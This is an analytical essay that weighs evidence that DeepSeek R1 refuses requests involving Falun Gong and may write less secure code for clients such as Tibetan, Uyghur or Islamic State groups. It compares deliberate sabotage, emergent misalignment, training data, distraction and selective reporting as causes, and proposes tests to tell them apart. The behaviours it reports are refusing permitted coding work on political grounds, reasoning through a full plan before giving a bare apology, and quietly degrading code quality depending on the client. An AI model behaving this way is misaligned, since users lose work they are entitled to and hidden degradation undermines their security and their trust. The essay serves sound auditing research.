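DeepSeek may have trained R1 to write weak code for these groups. Uren (2025) reports in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* that the American congressman Darin LaHood took a similar view, saying the research showed that the Chinese Communist Party would use any tool to undermine American security.

CrowdStrike doubts that R1 was deliberately trained to write insecure code and suggests that the behavior is a side effect of political training. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and training R1 to comply may have taught it to associate words like "Uyghurs" with negative things, so that it behaved badly when they appeared. CrowdStrike calls this a possible case of emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow way makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. Jan Betley and colleagues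 demonstrated this effect in 2025. They trained models to write insecure code without warning the user, and the models then also gave harmful advice in ordinary conversations.

That experiment makes CrowdStrike's suggestion more plausible but doesn't test it. Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code and found bad behavior elsewhere, while CrowdStrike proposes that political training led to insecure code.

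The training data may also be uneven. The Washington Post raised this possibility in September 2025, in a report that Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors* quotes at length. If code from projects in Tibet tends to be worse, a model that has learned to continue text in the same style may write worse code when the prompt mentions Tibet.

A Slashdot commenter suggested that the model is distracted. If it uses some of its reasoning to work out what Falun Gong has to do with a to-do list, it has less left for the list itself. Mentioning "the Monty Python movie crew" might have the same effect.

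Finally, the effect may be smaller than it looks because CrowdStrike reported its most striking results.

Deliberate training, negative associations and uneven data would each give R1 a learned disposition, because in all three cases it could write better code for these clients. Distraction would be a general weakness unrelated to the group.

### What changing the client rules out

Changing only the client rules out a simple lack of skill, as in any matched-pair audit. When no client was named, R1 wrote acceptable code for the same tasks 81 percent of the time. The test does not rule out any of the five explanations, or chance.

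The comparison between 19 and 27.2 percent also changes both the type of system and the place. The Washington Post reported that 22.8 percent of R1's answers for industrial control systems contained flaws, the highest rate for any type of request. If that figure comes from the same data and from prompts that named no place, Tibet added only 4.4 points. Neither source states whether it does. With 250 answers per wording, chance would produce a difference at least that large about a quarter of the time.

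Uren suspects CrowdStrike of cherry-picking. It gives an exact rate for an industrial control system in Tibet but none for Taiwan, Hong Kong or Tibet in general, and Uren assumes those results were less bad.

This objection is serious because there were so many comparisons. If the answers are independent, a gap of 8.2 points or more toward worse code has about a 1.5 percent chance of arising by luck. Comparing 120 wordings with the baseline would therefore produce about two such gaps on average, even if no wording had any effect. CrowdStrike reports that several wordings differed significantly from the baseline, but not how many did or whether it corrected for the number of tests.

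Even results that stood out by chance would mostly involve politically sensitive topics such as Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong, because most of the wordings tested appear to mention such topics. The published list appears to combine 12 general descriptions with nine geopolitical phrases, counting "none" as an option in each set, and to add 13 named organizations, which makes exactly 121 wordings. Six of the geopolitical phrases are sensitive in China, and they would appear in 72 of the wordings, or about 60 percent.

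Because of the same design, CrowdStrike could largely settle the matter with data it already has. "Based in Tibet" would appear in 12 wordings, or 3,000 answers. Comparing these with the 3,000 answers to prompts with the same general descriptions but no geopolitical phrase would measure Tibet's effect to within about 2 points.

The automated judge is another weak point. A human checked 85 of its grades and found that the judge identified vulnerable code correctly 91 percent of the time. Errors equally common for every client would make a real gap look slightly smaller. But the judge could create a false gap if it graded code more harshly when a comment or page title mentioned Uyghurs. Eighty-five checks across 121 wordings are too few to detect this, so a better design would remove the client's name before grading.

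CrowdStrike sells security products, and its article ends by inviting readers to try them. That is a good reason to ask for the full results, but it doesn't mean the reported results are wrong.

The Washington Post's figure for the Islamic State is harder to attribute to luck. When the militant group was to run the industrial control system, 42.1 percent of R1's answers were unsafe, compared with 22.8 percent for such systems in general. R1 refused 61 percent of requests for the group, so the rate may cover only the tasks it was willing to do, which could be atypical. Even so, the gap is probably too large to be due to chance, even if it was the largest of 120 comparisons. But people condemn the Islamic State almost everywhere, so R1 could have learned to associate it with harm without any training in Chinese politics.

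### A full plan followed by an apology

When R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong, its written reasoning often contained a detailed plan for the task, sometimes with system requirements and pieces of code. In one case, it called Falun Gong "a sensitive group" and then decided to focus on the technical side, but the final answer was still "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that request."

The plans are evidence against a lack of skill or a misunderstanding of the request. Distraction is also a poor explanation, because a distracted model would be more likely to write bad code than a standard apology. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded weights without DeepSeek's app or online service, so an outside filter can't have blocked the answers.

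This behavior, which CrowdStrike calls an "intrinsic kill switch", doesn't require a separate mechanism in R1. Post-training could have made R1 very likely to begin a final answer about Falun Gong with an apology, while having less effect on the preceding reasoning.

Other research supports an origin in training. *R1dacted* (2025) tested DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training, on 10,030 prompts that R1 had censored. V3 censored far fewer of them, which may mean that R1's later training strengthened the tendency to censor. But choosing prompts that R1 censored exaggerates the difference. If each model censored a random half of all sensitive prompts, R1 would have censored 100 percent of the chosen prompts and V3 about 50 percent.

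There is no similar evidence for the insecure code. CrowdStrike doesn't report any case of R1 planning in its reasoning to weaken a program. CrowdStrike's records could still help locate the problem. If R1's plans for Tibetan clients include login checks that are missing from the finished code, something goes wrong after the planning. If the plans already lack the checks, the client's name affects an earlier step. Written reasoning is an imperfect guide to how a model reaches its answer, so either result would be only a clue.

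### How Western models compare

CrowdStrike found that Western models almost always wrote the code for Falun Gong. The Washington Post reported that they did refuse to help the Islamic State. So the coding tasks weren't suspicious enough to make any cautious model refuse, and the name "Falun Gong" doesn't make language models in general refuse. Something in R1's training must have made the difference.

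We can learn much less about insecure code from this comparison. With no client named, R1's rate was 19 percent, close to one Western model's 16 percent. But CrowdStrike doesn't give the Western models' rates for Tibet or the Uyghurs. If those rates also rose by 8 points, distraction would become a much better explanation.

The best available substitute is a study by Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-OSS-120B write more than 35,000 programs while varying the user's stated nationality, gender and experience. These details often appeared in the models' reasoning and replies, but security flaws showed no systematic pattern across users. This is only mild evidence against distraction as an explanation, because the tasks were programming puzzles, which offer few chances to mishandle a password or a payment.

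CrowdStrike also tested a smaller model that DeepSeek had made by training a version of Meta's Llama on R1's answers. The effects were similar and often stronger. DeepSeek's pretraining data can't have affected this model directly, because Meta did the pretraining, but R1's answers could have passed on a tendency that R1 got from that data. Testing the same Llama model without the added training would show whether the effect came from R1.

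### Tests on newer models

Nobody seems to have published a replication on R1 itself. Neither CrowdStrike nor Uren reports a reply from DeepSeek.

Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) comes closest to a replication, using the same kind of system prompt with newer models. When the client was a US federal agency, the vulnerability score rose by 130 percent for Qwen3-Coder, 20 percent for MiniMax M2.5 and 5 percent for DeepSeek V4-Pro. It didn't change for Kimi K2.5, and it fell by 18 percent for the American model, Claude Opus 4.6.

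These results give little support to the claim about R1. A result for an American agency is weak evidence about a Tibetan one, and the report has no separate vulnerability figures for Tibet, the Uyghurs or Falun Gong. Booz Allen scored only 1,016 of its 3,389 test runs for vulnerabilities. Spread evenly over five models and 27 wordings, that would be seven or eight answers for each combination, so DeepSeek's 5 percent could easily be noise.

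DeepSeek's refusals did reappear. In one run, V4-Pro reasoned that China bans Falun Gong and concluded that it should decline to write the app. The frequency of such refusals is less clear. The technical appendix states that every Chinese model refused the China-related version of certain sensitive government tasks "in all cases", but Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* puts V4-Pro's average refusal rate on such tasks at 8 percent.

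Booz Allen, which sells AI evaluation services, wants the US government to ban Chinese models from its work, but acknowledges it has no proof that the flaws are intentional. Fox News asked two outside researchers about the report. Lukasz Olejnik thought unnatural political keywords might have changed the outputs. Lennart Heim found the study credible, but thought deliberate triggers were "pretty implausible" and a side effect of political training was more likely. DeepSeek did not respond to Fox News's request for comment.

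Luria (2026) reports a stricter test, this one on Qwen3-Coder, in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries. We Fixed It*. Luria's company, Hirundo, had the model build the same web service repeatedly for different clients, then attacked the finished apps. An app counted as vulnerable only if an attack worked, so the results didn't depend on a judge's opinion. The attacks succeeded against 70 percent of apps for a US defense contractor and 59 percent of those for a Chinese one. With a security instruction in every prompt, the rates were 74 percent for the US contractor and 59 percent for a neutral client, so giving both the same instruction didn't close the gap.

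Hirundo then gave the model extra training to remove its political censorship. Afterwards, the gaps Hirundo had highlighted were no longer statistically significant, which suggests that the censorship and the insecure code have a common source. Luria presents this as proof that the problem is in the weights, but when only the client's name changes, any effect has to come through the weights, even if the cause is distraction. It would be more informative to give another copy of the model the same amount of training on something unrelated to politics. If its gaps also disappeared, removing the censorship wouldn't be the reason.

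Hirundo sells such edits, and *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) lists several limits of the study. Hirundo chose this task because it showed the clearest gap of 11 tasks in a small sample. One comparison still showed a gap after the edit, and no outsider had replicated the result by November 2026.

### Which results would separate the causes?

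The next step should be to repeat the Tibet comparison with more data. Reliably detecting a rise from 22.8 to 27.2 percent takes about 1,500 answers per wording, six times as many as CrowdStrike collected. If the gap is real, four further tests could narrow down the cause:

- Replace Tibet and the Uyghurs with names that are about as rare in the training text but not sensitive in China, perhaps Bhutan and the Sámi.
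- Give R1 the same security checklist for every client.
- Compare R1 with DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model from which DeepSeek built it. A base model continues text, so the client's name could go in a comment at the top of a program.
- Find the direction in R1's internal states that separates groups it describes with disapproval from other groups, then steer against it while R1 writes code.

| Cause | Rare, neutral names | Same checklist for all | Base against post-trained model | Steering against disapproval |
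|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate training | No gap | Gap may remain | Gap only after post-training | Uncertain |
| Negative associations from political training | No gap | Gap may shrink | Gap mostly after post-training | Gap shrinks |
| Poorer training data | Gap only if code linked to those names is also poor | Gap shrinks | Gap already in base model | Little change |
| Distraction | Similar gap | Gap probably shrinks | Gap possible in both | Little change |
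| Selective reporting | No gap | Little or no gap to close | Little or no gap in either | Little or no gap to change |

The base model comparison looks promising because political preferences can arise late in training. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) asked seven pairs of models which country had acted more justifiably in invented disputes. The base version of Qwen 2.5 was close to neutral about China, while the post-trained version favored it at odds of about 18 to 1. They didn't test DeepSeek or look at code, so R1's insecure code could still have a different origin.

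Deliberate training and negative associations predict similar results in much of the table. To tell them apart, an auditor could ask R1 to help the same clients with tasks unrelated to security, such as writing a recipe or a spreadsheet formula. Negative associations should make those answers worse too, but training aimed at sabotaging software might not. The PayPal example already doesn't fit sabotage well, because an attacker can't exploit a program that won't run.

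### Separate verdicts for refusals and insecure code

The evidence that R1 has a learned disposition to refuse requests involving Falun Gong is strong. Its 45 percent refusal rate is far too high to be a chance result of testing 121 wordings, R1 could plan the work it refused, and Western models did the same work. The disposition most likely came from training to satisfy Chinese content rules. It is unknown whether anyone at DeepSeek singled out Falun Gong or R1 generalized from other examples.

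There is moderate evidence that the client's description affects the security of R1's code, mostly because of the Islamic State result. The evidence that mentioning Tibet makes the code worse is weak, since much of the reported rise may come from the industrial control system. If the effect is real, negative associations from political training are a reasonable guess at the cause, and the Qwen3-Coder experiment gives that guess some indirect support. Distraction and uneven training data are also possible causes. There is almost no evidence of deliberate sabotage. CrowdStrike could make the conclusion about Tibet much firmer by publishing its results for all 121 wordings.
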